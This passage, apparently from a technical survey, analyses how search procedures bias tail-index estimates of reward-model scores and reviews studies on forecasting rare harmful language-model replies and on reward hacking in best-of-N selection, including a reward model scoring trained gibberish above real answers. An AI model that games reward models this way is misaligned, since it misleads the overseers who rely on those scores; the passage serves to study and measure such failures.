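Yano and colleagues were studying a different problem, which happens to show how a small m can mislead. A language model answers a question many times, and a reward model picks the winner. If correct answers have the higher average reward but incorrect answers have the larger spread, then correct answers win when there are few candidates and incorrect ones win when there are many. For Gaussian rewards with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, where c stands for correct and w for wrong, they put the changeover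 near

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and incorrect answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.25, this gives about 3,000 candidates, which is only a first approximation. The exact tail functions cross at a score of 5, and about one in 32,000 answers of either kind scores higher. An evaluator who fitted a tail to the winners of best-of-100 would mostly describe the correct answers, although the incorrect ones determine the far tail. Both groups are Gaussian here, so ξ is zero either way. If the incorrect answers had a power-law tail that emerged only at such rare levels, the estimate of ξ would be wrong.

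### Oversampling high scores by a power

Many searches favour high scores more strongly the higher they are. A convenient model is w(s) proportional to s^δ. If the base tail is a power law with exponent α, its density falls like s^(−α−1). Multiplying by s^δ gives a density that falls like s^(−(α−δ)−1), so the searched scores follow a power law with exponent α − δ. The estimated index becomes

ξ(search) = 1/(α − δ)

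With α = 4, the true ξ is 0.25. Setting δ = 2 raises it to 0.5, where the variance becomes infinite, and setting δ = −4 lowers it to 0.125. When δ is negative, higher-scoring outputs are harder for the search to reach, perhaps because the best outputs occupy tiny regions far from where the search starts.

| α = 4 | Exponent of searched scores | Estimated ξ | Apparent chance of exceeding 10 times the threshold |
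| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| δ = 0 (random draws) | 4 | 0.25 | 1 in 10,000 |
| δ = −4 | 8 | 0.125 | 1 in 100,000,000 |

No statistic computed from the searched scores alone can distinguish these cases from random draws. Scores from the δ = −4 search follow a power law with exponent 8, so both estimators will fit them well, with small standard errors.

Positive values of δ arise in practice, for example in genetic algorithms that select survivors with probability proportional to score. In a very large population with no mutation, each round of selection multiplies the density by s, so two rounds give δ = 2. After four rounds, δ equals α in this example and s^δ·f(s) has an infinite integral, so no search distribution exists in the limit. In any real population, a few of the highest scorers come to dominate.

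Methods for choosing among a language model's replies also use such weights. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) explain in *Best-of-Tails* that replacing the usual KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which punishes large changes in probability more severely, gives weights that grow linearly with the reward (δ = 1). They also use Tsallis divergence, a family of penalties with an adjustable order a. Its weights grow like s^(1/(a−1)) at high rewards, so an order of 1.5 corresponds to δ = 2. Weights like these would change the index of unbounded power-law scores, but Hsu and colleagues scale their rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights don't change the index at a finite upper limit because s^δ is nearly constant there. Their method applies Hill's formula to the random candidates before weighting them, which is the right order.

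A power weight does not change an index of zero either. For example, multiplying an exponential tail by s² gives a gamma distribution, for which ξ is still 0. The weight changes the index only when the index is positive, which is the case an evaluator most needs to measure correctly. If δ is known, the evaluator can correct the estimated exponent by adding δ back. If the evaluator instead knows the sampling probability of each output, importance weights can correct the estimate without assuming that the search weight is a power of the score.

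### Exponential weights

Exponential tilting multiplies base probabilities by e^(λs). A KL penalty gives weights of e^(U/β), which is exponential tilting with s = U and λ = 1/β. The effect depends on the kind of tail the base distribution has.

Search turns an exponential tail with rate 1 into an exponential tail with rate 1 − λ, provided λ is below 1. A peaks-over-threshold fit still correctly gives ξ = 0, but its scale estimate is wrong. With λ = 0.9, the excesses are on average ten times as large as they would be without search. The apparent chance that a score above the threshold exceeds it by more than 20 is e^(−2), or 14%, when the true chance is about 2 in a billion.

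A Gaussian with variance 1 moves up by λ and keeps its spread. Its index also stays at zero.

A power law can't be exponentially tilted for any positive λ, because e^(λs) grows faster than any power of s shrinks, so the weighted probabilities have an infinite sum. The same is true of every other heavy-tailed distribution, including the lognormal and the stretched exponential.

The weights on a finite set of outputs always have a finite sum, so a program will run without an error. In 10,000 draws from a power law with exponent 2 that starts at 1, the highest score will be somewhere near 100 and the next near 70. With λ = 1, the highest gets about e^30 times the weight of the next, so practically all the weight is on one output. This becomes more likely as the tail gets heavier. If the evaluator samples repeatedly from this fixed set, every sample is the same output, all the log-ratios in Hill's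 formula are zero, and the estimate is ξ = 0, although the true value is 0.5.

Drawing a new set of 10,000 each time gives a very different estimate, close to 0.5, because the search then returns the maximum of each set, as in ordinary best-of-m sampling. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n candidates and picks one at random, with weights that increase exponentially with the score. With a fixed weighting, the method's output approaches the tilted distribution as n grows. A heavy-tailed score has no tilted distribution, so a larger n just gives a higher maximum.

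A strong tilt can make the approximation inaccurate even when the tails are light. *Fundamental limits for weighted empirical approximations of tilted distributions* (2025) shows that the number of draws needed for an accurate approximation grows polynomially with the amount of tilt if the variable is bounded, but faster than any polynomial if it is unbounded. Tilting a standard Gaussian with λ = 5 moves its mean to 5, a level that only one base draw in 3.5 million exceeds. An evaluator with 30,000 draws would give nearly all the weight to a few scores around 4, and their spacing would reveal little about the base or the tilted distribution.

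Even an exactly tilted distribution may have lost much of the base distribution's shape. Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick (1999) proved in *Limit laws for exponential families* that as the tilt increases towards its upper limit, the rescaled distribution can converge only to a Gaussian, gamma or reversed gamma shape. Base distributions that differ in the ordinary range can therefore look alike after strong tilting.

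Tilting can create a false heavy tail in one way, by cancelling the exponential decay of a light-tailed score. If the score's density is proportional to s^(−3)·e^(−s) above 1, tilting with λ = 0.99 leaves s^(−3)·e^(−0.01s), which is hard to distinguish from a power law with ξ = 0.5 until scores approach 100. At λ = 1 the exponential factor disappears and the searched scores have an exact power-law tail. The evaluator would correctly measure ξ = 0.5 for the search distribution and wrongly attribute it to the base distribution.

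### Hill-climbing that stalls

Weighting can correct for a search only if the search can still reach every score and changes just how often each one appears. A hill-climber, which makes small changes to an output and keeps those that raise its score, may never reach the highest scores. It stops improving when no small change helps or when its budget runs out.

Suppose the true tail is a power law with P(S > x) = x^(−2) for x above 1, so ξ = 0.5. An evaluator runs a hill-climber 100 times from random starting points, and the final scores are normally distributed with mean 20 and standard deviation 1. The 11th-highest score will be about 21.2, and the ten above it will exceed it by about half a point on average. Hill's formula with k = 10 therefore gives an estimate for ξ of roughly 0.5/21, or 0.02. The usual standard error is 0.007, so the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 0.04, which excludes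 the true value of 0.5.

The estimate of 0.02 indicates a light tail with little apparent uncertainty, although the base distribution has infinite variance. It is the spread of the stalling points divided by their height, so it would be the same whatever the base distribution. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Peaks over threshold does little better. Because the searched scores are Gaussian, it would typically give a ξ slightly below zero, with a standard error near 0.3.

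Comparing the search with random draws can sometimes reveal the problem. In this example, one random draw in 400 scores above 20. If each run took 1,000 steps, the evaluator could have scored 100,000 random outputs with the same compute. About 250 of them would have exceeded 20, and the highest would probably have been above 200. But if the power law began at 0.01 instead of 1, only one draw in 4 million would exceed 20. The search would then look very successful, even though the tail estimate would be just as wrong.

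When a run stops because its budget ends, one might treat its final score as censored, meaning that it is a lower limit on the score the run would have reached. *On Extreme Value Index Estimation under Random Censoring* (2017) compares estimators for censored data, including a version of Hill's, and reports an earlier small simulation in which that version did best for power-law-type tails. The usual theory assumes that the cut-off is independent of the value it hides. A search budget probably breaks that assumption, because runs that would climb highest tend to need the most steps. Even a perfect correction for censoring would recover only the distribution of scores at which the hill-climber would eventually stop, which need not resemble the base distribution. The final scores of stalled runs contain too little information to correct the estimate.

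### Near-copies and the extremal index

An optimizer that logs every step records many outputs that differ by a token or two and have almost the same score. If the top 300 scores come from 15 distinct groups of 20 near-identical outputs, they carry about as much information as 15 scores.

Hill's standard error of ξ/√k should then use k = 15 instead of 300. For ξ = 0.5, the reported standard error is 0.03, but the correct value is 0.13, which is √20, or about 4.5, times as large. The 95% interval should be 0.25 to 0.75, but the evaluator would report 0.44 to 0.56. The estimate itself is unbiased in this case.

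Unequal cluster sizes make the error larger. If N is the number of copies of a find, the variance grows by a factor of E[N²]/E[N]. When half the finds appear once and half appear 39 times, the average is still 20 copies, but the standard error is too small by a factor of 6.2.

The estimate is also biased if higher-scoring finds have more copies. This can happen when a climber spends longer near a high peak because improvements become rarer there. If the number of copies grows like s^δ, the effect on ξ is the same as oversampling by s^δ, and the estimated tail is too heavy.

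Statisticians measure the clustering of extremes with the extremal index θ, which lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a series has n scores, and τ of them are expected to exceed some high level. The chance that none exceeds it is about e^(−τ) if the scores are independent and about e^(−θτ) if they are clustered. The maximum of n clustered scores therefore behaves like the maximum of only θn independent ones. Independent scores have θ = 1, and clusters of 20 copies have θ = 0.05.

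The extremal index usually equals 1 divided by the average cluster size. *Clustering indices and decay of correlations in non-Markovian models* (2018) gives models in which it doesn't, and one in which the index doesn't exist because the quantity whose limit would define it keeps fluctuating.

*Extremal Indices, Geometric Ergodicity of Markov Chains, and MCMC* (Roberts, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2008) calculates θ for the random-walk Metropolis algorithm, a widely used search-like procedure. To sample from a density π, the algorithm proposes a random step from the current point x to a new point y. It accepts the step with probability π(y)/π(x), or with certainty if that ratio is above 1, and otherwise stays at x. In the long run the visited points have density π, so the search distribution equals the base distribution.

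Their results depend on the tail of π:

| Tail of π | Extremal index θ | Time to reach a rare level, compared with independent draws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lighter than exponential, such as Gaussian | 1/2 | Twice as long |
| Exponential | Between 0 and 1/2 | More than twice as long |
| Power law or stretched exponential | 0 | Longer by a factor that grows without limit |

The value of 1/2 comes from how the algorithm treats proposed steps high in a Gaussian tail. Half of them go up, and the algorithm almost always rejects these and repeats the current value. The other half go down, and it accepts them. The number of consecutive scores above a high threshold is therefore like the number of coin tosses up to the first head, which averages two.

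When scores follow a power law, a point above a high threshold is usually far above it. An algorithm that takes small steps needs a very long time to get back below the threshold, so the clusters of high scores grow without limit as the threshold rises. In the long run, the algorithm must spend the right fraction of its time at high scores. Because each visit is so long, visits must be very rare, and a run of ordinary length will usually contain none.

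This is the nearest published support for the stalling example. Even an algorithm that samples the correct distribution in the long run reaches the extremes of a heavy tail late, so most finite runs will make the tail look lighter than it is. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this may explain why users of such algorithms often find the main region of a distribution but underestimate its spread. Their analysis starts the algorithm from its long-run distribution, which a real user can't do. *Quenched phantom distribution functions for Markov chains* (Jakubowski and Truszczyński, 2018) shows that, for a large class of such algorithms, the long-run behaviour of the maxima can be recovered from runs with a fixed starting point.

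### Hill's estimator on dependent scores

Drees (2007), in *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence*, reviews proofs, the earliest from about 1990, that Hill's estimator still centres on the true ξ with approximately normal errors when scores are dependent, under certain conditions. The series must be stationary, meaning its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and the dependence between scores must fade as the gap between them grows. The proofs also require k to grow slowly enough for the bias to vanish. *Conditional Extreme Value Estimation for Dependent Time Series* (2025) extends such results to tails that depend on other measured variables.

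What changes is the variance. Drees gives a formula for a series in which each score is φ times the previous one plus an independent power-law shock. For the absolute values of the series, the variance of Hill's estimator is

(ξ²/k) · (1 + |φ|^(1/ξ)) / (1 − |φ|^(1/ξ))

With ξ = 0.5 and φ = 0.8, the variance is 4.6 times its usual value and the standard error is about 2.1 times its usual value. With φ = 0.99, which may be closer to the value for an optimizer that changes one token at a time, the standard error is about 10 times its usual value.

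The extremal index alone doesn't determine this correction. At φ = 0.8 the index is 0.36, so the average cluster has 2.8 members, but the variance grows 4.6-fold because the clusters differ in size. Drees also describes a series for which even the full distribution of cluster sizes doesn't determine the variance of Hill's estimator.

One remedy is to keep only the highest score from each cluster, as with storms, but Drees notes that clusters are often hard to separate and that discarding the other scores can waste a lot of data. Another remedy is to keep every score and correct the standard error.

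A more ambitious remedy is to model the dependence, subtract it and estimate the tail from what remains. Drees tested this on series of 2,000 values with φ = 0.8, estimating the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds. When the model was right and the shocks followed an exact power law, the root mean square error was 6.1, compared with 15.4 for the direct method. Drees then added a small logarithmic term that standard tests rarely detected. With this term and shocks drawn from a shifted power law with ξ = 0.3, the error was 15.4 for the model-based method and 2.1 for the direct method. An evaluator is unlikely to have an accurate statistical model of an optimizer's path, so the direct method with a corrected standard error is the safer choice.

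None of these theorems covers a hill-climber that is still improving. Its scores rise over time, so the series is not stationary, and the scores do not follow the base distribution. Keeping one score per run removes the near-copies and gives a valid standard error, but the remaining scores may still be the endpoints of stalled runs. The theorems are more useful for procedures such as Metropolis sampling, if the run is long enough. That condition is demanding for heavy tails, because when clusters keep growing with the threshold, there is no fixed correction factor to apply.

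### Stopping when a high score appears

An evaluator may draw outputs independently at random but stop at the first one that scores above some alarming level. Every score comes from the base distribution, but the sample is biased because it always ends with a very high score.

Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn (2019), in *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*, studied this problem in flood planning, where agencies often order a new analysis just after a flood. In December 2015 the river Lune reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest flow on record for any UK river. Data up to 2014 implied that such a flow should occur less than once in 1,000 years. Including 2015 changed the estimate to about once in 200 years. That one observation, out of 48, also changed the fitted ξ from −0.07, which implies a finite maximum, to 0.04, which implies a power-law tail.

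Leaving out the final value introduces the opposite bias. For exponential scores and a fixed stopping level c, Barlow and colleagues derived the exact bias of the estimated mean, which also sets every extrapolated level. Measuring c in units of the true mean, the relative bias is

- with the final score: c/(e^c − 1) · [c/(1 − e^(−c)) − 1]
- without it: −c/(e^c − 1)

If one draw in 100 exceeds the stopping level, these are +17% and −5%. If one in 1,000 does, they are +4% and −0.7%. In simulations with a true ξ of 0.2, the standard estimate was usually too high. Leaving out the last value gave an average estimate below 0.1 when the stopping level typically took fewer than 50 draws to reach.

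The likelihood has the same form whether the evaluator fixed the sample size in advance or waited for a high score, so the bias isn't visible in the fitted model. Barlow and colleagues correct for it by conditioning on the stopping rule. Their full version divides the likelihood by the probability that the last value exceeds the stopping level and no earlier value does. This nearly removes the bias, and under a fixed stopping level its 95% intervals have close to the intended coverage, although they can be wide. A partial version conditions only on the last value. It has smaller errors overall, but its 95% intervals contain the true value only 80% to 95% of the time. For the Lune, the two versions gave ξ of −0.04 and −0.05.

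The bias depends on the exact stopping rule. If the analyst re-estimates the stopping level after each draw, Barlow and colleagues prove that the bias disappears for exponential scores, and in their simulations the standard estimate of ξ had very little bias. They suggest the full version when the rule is unknown.

Optional stopping is a smaller problem in large samples. A final score 20 times the threshold contributes log(20)/k to Hill's estimate, which is 0.30 when k = 10 but only 0.01 when k = 300. Optional stopping therefore matters most for expensive evaluations that produce only a few extreme scores.

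Adaptive sampling is less harmful to tail estimates when it chooses which system to sample and keeps every result. Ahn and Kim (2025), in *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, allocate a fixed number of draws among several systems to find the one with the lightest power-law tail. Earlier results determine which system gets the next draw, but each draw is an independent sample from that system's distribution. They show that at sufficiently extreme levels, ranking by tail index and ranking by the probability of a large loss identify the same best system. An evaluator could use this approach to compare several language models without running an optimizer on their outputs.

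### Bias and repair by search mechanism

A practical optimizer may keep the best of several candidates, build on it until progress stalls, log near-copies and stop at the first success. These behaviors bias the tail index estimate in different directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

| Mechanism | Effect on the estimate of ξ | Can the evaluator repair it? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
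| Best of m independent draws | None above a high enough threshold; Hill too high if the threshold is low | Yes; dividing the tail function by m also recovers its level | Derivation; limit theorem in Yano and colleagues |
| Oversampling by s^δ, δ > 0 | Too high for power laws | Yes, if δ or the sampling probabilities are known | Derivation; examples of weights in Hsu and colleagues |
| Undersampling by s^δ, δ < 0 | Too low for power laws | In principle, but few high scores remain to work with | Derivation |
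| Exponential tilting of a light tail | Usually none, but the scale is wrong; can be too high near the largest possible tilt | Yes, if λ is known and the tilt is moderate | Derivation; limit shapes in Balkema and colleagues |
| Exponential weights on a fixed set from a heavy tail | Falls to zero | Yes, by using the original random draws | Derivation |
| Hill-climbing that stalls | Far too low | No, not from the final scores alone | Derivation; related slow behaviour in Roberts and colleagues |
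| Near-copies, equally common at all high scores | No consistent direction; standard error too small | Yes, by keeping one score per cluster or correcting the error | Derivation; theorems in Drees |
| Near-copies, more common at higher scores | Too high for power laws | Yes, if the evaluator can identify and remove the copies | Derivation |
| Stopping at a fixed high score | Too high with the last score, too low without it | Largely, by conditioning on the stopping rule | Barlow and colleagues |

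## Tail estimates on language models from random draws

An evaluator who draws at random avoids all of these biases, but the sample may still be too small and the tail model may still be wrong. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured tails this way on language models and reward models, and their results are a baseline for judging estimates from searched samples.

### Forecasting the most dangerous query

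A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before releasing it to users who send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test set to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger set will be.

A language model's replies are partly random, so a query that usually gets a refusal may occasionally get a harmful answer. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that a single reply to it shows the behaviour in question. This probability can distinguish between queries that all look safe in a short test. Queries with probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion will probably both get a refusal on the first try, but the 1-in-1,000 query is far more dangerous if many people send it.

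The base distribution here is a distribution over queries, and each query's score is its elicitation probability p. Since p can't exceed 1, Jones and colleagues stretch the scale with two logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The inner part, −log p, is the surprisal of the behaviour in nats, which falls to zero as p approaches 1. The outer logarithm spreads the values over the whole number line. A p of 1 in a billion becomes −3.0, a p of 0.5 becomes 0.37 and a p of 0.99 becomes 4.6.

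They then assume that ψ has an exponential tail (ξ = 0), so that the logarithm of its tail function is a straight line far enough out:

log P(ψ of a random query > x) ≈ ax + b, with a negative

They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extend the line. Under this fit, the surprisal of the most dangerous query shrinks as a power of the number of queries. Suppose it is 20 nats for the worst query in 100 and 10 nats for the worst in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries halves it, so the forecast is 5 nats for 10,000 queries and 2.5 nats for 100,000. The elicitation probability rises from 2 in a billion at 100 queries to 8% at 100,000.

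With ten points, even the most efficient estimator of the slope would have a standard error of about 30%. An error of that size in either direction would move the forecast for 100,000 queries to about 2% or 19%.

Jones and colleagues expect an exponential tail in ψ by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computation used. They treat drawing more queries as a similar kind of optimization. They leave tests of other tail shapes to future work.

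### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful. The queries imitate an attacker's, but they are independent draws from one prompt, so the usual statistical assumptions hold. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They mostly measured the probability that a model would output one specific harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. They then used 100 to 1,000 evaluation queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

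They compared the line with a normal distribution fitted to every ψ in the evaluation set. They call this baseline lognormal because it makes −log p lognormal. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

| Quantity to predict | Line through the top ten | Lognormal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
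| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means a typical forecast of the highest probability was wrong by a factor of about 50. About 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of 10, so the others must have missed by well over a factor of 100 on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, and the average absolute error was below 0.02.

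The line underestimated the highest probability in 34% of cases and the lognormal fit did so in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the line tends to overestimate the risk. When Jones and colleagues used it to choose between two models for writing attacks, the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

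Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the fitted line's error on the highest probability from 2.0 to 1.3, but cut the lognormal baseline's error by only 0.08. For the share of queries above a set probability, averaging the forecasts from many evaluation sets halved the line's error but barely changed the baseline's. Averaging removes random variation but not bias, so the baseline's error is mostly bias. We can't tell from this comparison whether that bias comes from assuming a normal shape or from fitting the whole sample, because the two methods differ in both respects.

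The approach also worked when the researchers counted harmful replies directly. They sampled 100 or 500 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword that indicated a harmful reply. The average error was 0.17 powers of ten, and 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the highest probability would exceed 0.5. Sampling replies takes far more computation, which importance sampling could reduce. Another test used multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and similar behaviour, with 100,000 system prompts for ordinary assistants as the queries. The error was 0.06, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

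Jones and colleagues also discuss the alternative of optimizing for rare behaviours, either over prompts or by fine-tuning the model. They expect this to produce false positives, when the optimizer finds a case too rare ever to occur in practice, and false negatives, when it misses a behaviour because it searches the wrong kind of input or stops at a local optimum. The extremely improbable text that Kwa and colleagues found would have been a false positive if its score had been alarming.

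Their own forecasts depend on another assumption, that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. They did not test what happens when it fails, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model. They suggest weighing the two kinds of assumption against each other, which seems right because a forecast and a search are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

### Gaussian fits to the top of the reward scale

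In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) compared fits to a whole sample with fits to only its upper tail. They took two partial solutions to competition mathematics problems, had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with a Skywork reward model. A Gaussian fitted to all 5,000 scores gave R² values of 0.985 and 0.971 between observed and predicted quantiles. A truncated Gaussian fitted to the top 20% gave 0.996 and 0.999. The score distributions for nine other partial solutions looked similar, with irregular bodies and upper tails close to Gaussian.

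These values are good evidence against an exponential tail in the range sampled, since an exponential tail would give an R² of about 0.97 in the same comparison. They are not evidence against heavy tails in general, because a lognormal whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1 is heavy-tailed and would give about 0.999.

Li and colleagues predict the best of N completions by computing the mean and variance of the top 10% of a small sample, finding the Gaussian whose top 10% would match them, and calculating its expected maximum over N draws. They prove that the error scales roughly as √(log N / m), where m is the number of completions sampled. The proof assumes that the density is exactly Gaussian above the threshold, so it gives no guarantee if the tail changes shape further out.

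The predictions helped Li and colleagues allocate computation. They sampled a few completions of each of several partial solutions, predicted which one had the highest potential maximum, and spent the remaining budget on it. With 500 completions per problem, the highest rewards on 30 problems added up to 91.2, compared with 61.5 when they chose the partial solution with the best average. Under their schedule, each fit used only about five scores. The comparison measures reward, so it does not show that the chosen answers were correct.

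### Correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues scored far more text. They used six reward models to score an existing collection of responses to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model.

They fitted nine distributions to the scores of Pythia-12B's correct and incorrect answers on a mathematics benchmark, and conclude that standard distributions describe the scores reasonably well. The results for the smallest Skywork model are more mixed. The normal distribution passed a standard goodness-of-fit test for 45% of problems with correct answers and 23% with incorrect ones. The heavier-tailed Student's t did about equally well, at 44% and 27%. Allowing the normal distribution to be skewed raised the rates to 65% and 43%, so asymmetry mattered more than a heavier tail. None of the nine distributions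 passed for even half of the problems with incorrect answers.

These fits describe whole distributions, so they provide little information about extremes. The published likelihoods also imply that each fit used only about 300 incorrect answers, although each problem had 10,000 responses.

In all 18 tabulated combinations of reward model and dataset, correct answers had the higher average score. In 16 of them, incorrect answers had the larger variance, so under the Gaussian theory of best-of-m selection, incorrect answers would eventually be selected as m grows. This inference is weakened by the left skew of many of the distributions, which Starling's scores on Llama's text also showed. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the scores of incorrect answers were left-skewed for all six reward models, so much of their extra variance comes from very low scores, which are never selected.

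Accuracy did decline on some problems, but only with many candidates. On problems that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking, the responses selected by the smallest Skywork model were correct 15.8% of the time with 32 candidates, 16.3% with 256 and 3.7% with 8,192. The classification presumably depends on the decline, so the size of the drop is not a fair estimate for other problems. Also, when 8,192 candidates are drawn from a pool of 10,000, most trials for each problem select the same top-scoring response.

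### A "heavy tail" below a ceiling

Best-of-Tails, the method of Hsu and colleagues, estimates a tail index separately for each prompt and uses it to decide how strongly to favour high rewards. The rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the method works with the gap U = 1 − r between a response's reward r and the maximum. It assumes that near the ceiling

P(U ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ)

The reciprocal 1/U then follows a power law with index κ, which Hill's formula can estimate.

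Hsu and colleagues call the tail heavy when κ is large, meaning that many responses score close to the maximum. If κ = 3, one response in ten is within 0.001 of the maximum. If κ = 1/3, only one in 1,000 is within 0.1 of it. In the ordinary sense, both tails are light because the scores have a finite upper limit. The usual index is ξ = −κ, so the tail they call heavier has the more negative ξ. In their introduction, however, they say that heavy tails leave more room for exploration and extreme rewards, which fits the ordinary meaning better.

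The line that Jones and colleagues fit describes the same shape. It implies that the share of queries with surprisal below y is proportional to a power of y, and surprisal is almost equal to the gap 1 − p when p is close to 1.

Measuring from a ceiling avoids the arbitrary zero, but the evaluator must get the ceiling right. Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 0.9, so the correct κ is 1. If the evaluator assumes a maximum of 1, the Hill estimate from the top tenth of the scores is about 0.29. The method would then greatly underestimate how common rewards near the real limit are.

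Hsu and colleagues report that adapting selection to κ worked better than fixed selection rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences. This supports using κ to guide selection in practice, but it isn't evidence about whether an unbounded reward has a heavy tail, because scaling rewards to a fixed maximum rules out a heavy tail.

### Whether the highest scores mean good answers

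A tail index describes scores alone, while the harm from selecting high scores depends on how good the high-scoring answers are. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measure that relationship directly. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the score distribution. The expected quality of the best of N is then

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1

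This formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so adding a constant to the scores or stretching their scale does not change the result. It also implies that more candidates can lower quality only if Q decreases somewhere.

For bounded quality and independent errors, Gui and colleagues find the same contrast between Gaussian and heavy-tailed errors as Kwa and colleagues did. With heavy-tailed errors, quality eventually returns to the average of a random pick. They add the intermediate case of exponential errors, in which quality levels off below its maximum.

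The decline in quality under heavy tails can be too slow to observe. Gui and colleagues simulated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each kind of error. With power-law exponents between 2.5 and 6, quality always rose and then fell. With an exponent of 30, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theory guarantees an eventual decline.

They tested 13 reward models on real answers to five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring responses with the average. The top four were worse in only six combinations, all in Python programming. One involved a 7B Starling reward model, from the family whose scores Kwa and colleagues judged consistent with a light tail. Picking the program it scored highest out of 32, rather than a random one, lowered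 correctness by 16.5 percentage points.

In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 1,819 mathematics problems. When the reward models were given both question and answer, none of the four showed a statistically supported decline in correctness as the number of candidates grew. When one of them, a Tulu model, was given the answers without the questions, correctness on the harder problems peaked at four candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. The change of input format may explain this drop better than the missing question, since there was no clear decline when the question was masked but the format was kept.

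Gui and colleagues also checked which statistics predict where limiting N helps on held-out data. For each statistic, they measured the probability that it ranks a case where the limit helps above one where it does not, so guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.98 for the correctness of the top responses, 0.97 for the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy, and 0.36 (interval 0.13 to 0.59) for the spread of the upper tail of the reward scores, which ignores correctness. This evidence suggests that evaluators with correctness labels should use them and give little weight to the shape of the reward tail.

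### How rare an output these samples can contain

Across these measurements, reward scores on ordinary model-written text show no clear power-law tail in the range that the samples cover. Fits to the top of a sample predict its extremes better than fits to the whole sample, as Jones et al. and Li et al. both found. The scores of correct and incorrect answers can have different tails, and fitting a single distribution to all scores hides this difference.

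All of these findings stop at the rarest level that each sample contains.

| Study | Random draws from each base distribution | Rarest level observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jones and colleagues | 100,000 queries per substance | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Yano and colleagues | 10,000 answers per problem and model | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Li and colleagues | 5,000 completions per partial solution | About 1 in 5,000 |
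| Gui and colleagues | 32 or 256 answers per problem | About 1 in 256 |

A finite sample can miss a rare heavy-tailed component, just as it can miss the altered tails that Gösgens and colleagues considered. Gui and colleagues work out the consequences for best-of-N selection. If a share π of answers has heavy-tailed errors, however small π is, quality must eventually return to the average as N grows. But at a budget of N, those answers change expected quality by at most Nπ times its range. With π at 1 in 100,000 and N = 256, that is less than 0.3% of the range, so even a perfectly measured curve would look almost the same without them.

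Pooling the samples does not help enough. Yano and colleagues scored about 29 million responses. If the base model produces a class of texts with a total probability of 10^(−12) on every problem, the chance that even one such text appears among those responses is about 3 in 100,000. Yet a policy could devote 1% of its output to that class with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 0.2 nats.

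The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which rated trained gibberish far above GPT-5's answers, also scored the answers behind Li and colleagues' nine additional Gaussian fits. It is one of the six models that Yano and colleagues used as well. A Gaussian fitted to ordinary mathematical solutions predicts how often better-scoring solutions of that kind will appear. It can predict the gibberish only if the same factors raise the scores of both ordinary solutions and gibberish, and a sample without gibberish provides no way to test that.

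## Estimating known optima from heuristic search results

Nobody knows the true tail of a reward model's scores, so an evaluator can't check a tail estimate from searched scores against it. Operations researchers can make this kind of check on a related problem. Since the 1970s, they have fitted extreme-value distributions to the output of optimizers to estimate the best possible solution, and exact methods can find the true optimum for many test problems.

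A standard example is the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. Listing every tour is impractical for all but small problems, so practitioners use heuristics, methods that find good tours without proving that they are the best. Golden (1976), in *A Statistical Approach to the TSP*, estimated the shortest tour length from the results of one such heuristic. *Statistical and Machine Learning Approaches for Estimating Optimal Solution Values*, a thesis that Golden advised, is a more recent example of work on the topic.

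### From ten runs to an estimated optimum

Run a heuristic n times from independent random starts. Each run examines many tours and returns the shortest one it found. Suppose each result behaves like the shortest of a large number of independent random draws. No tour can be shorter than the optimum a, so the limit theorem for extremes leads to the Weibull type:

P(result ≤ z) = 1 − exp(−[(z − a)/b]^c)

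Here b is the scale parameter and c is the shape parameter. Just above a, this probability is close to [(z − a)/b]^c. If we negate the lengths so that higher values are better, the tail index is ξ = −1/c.

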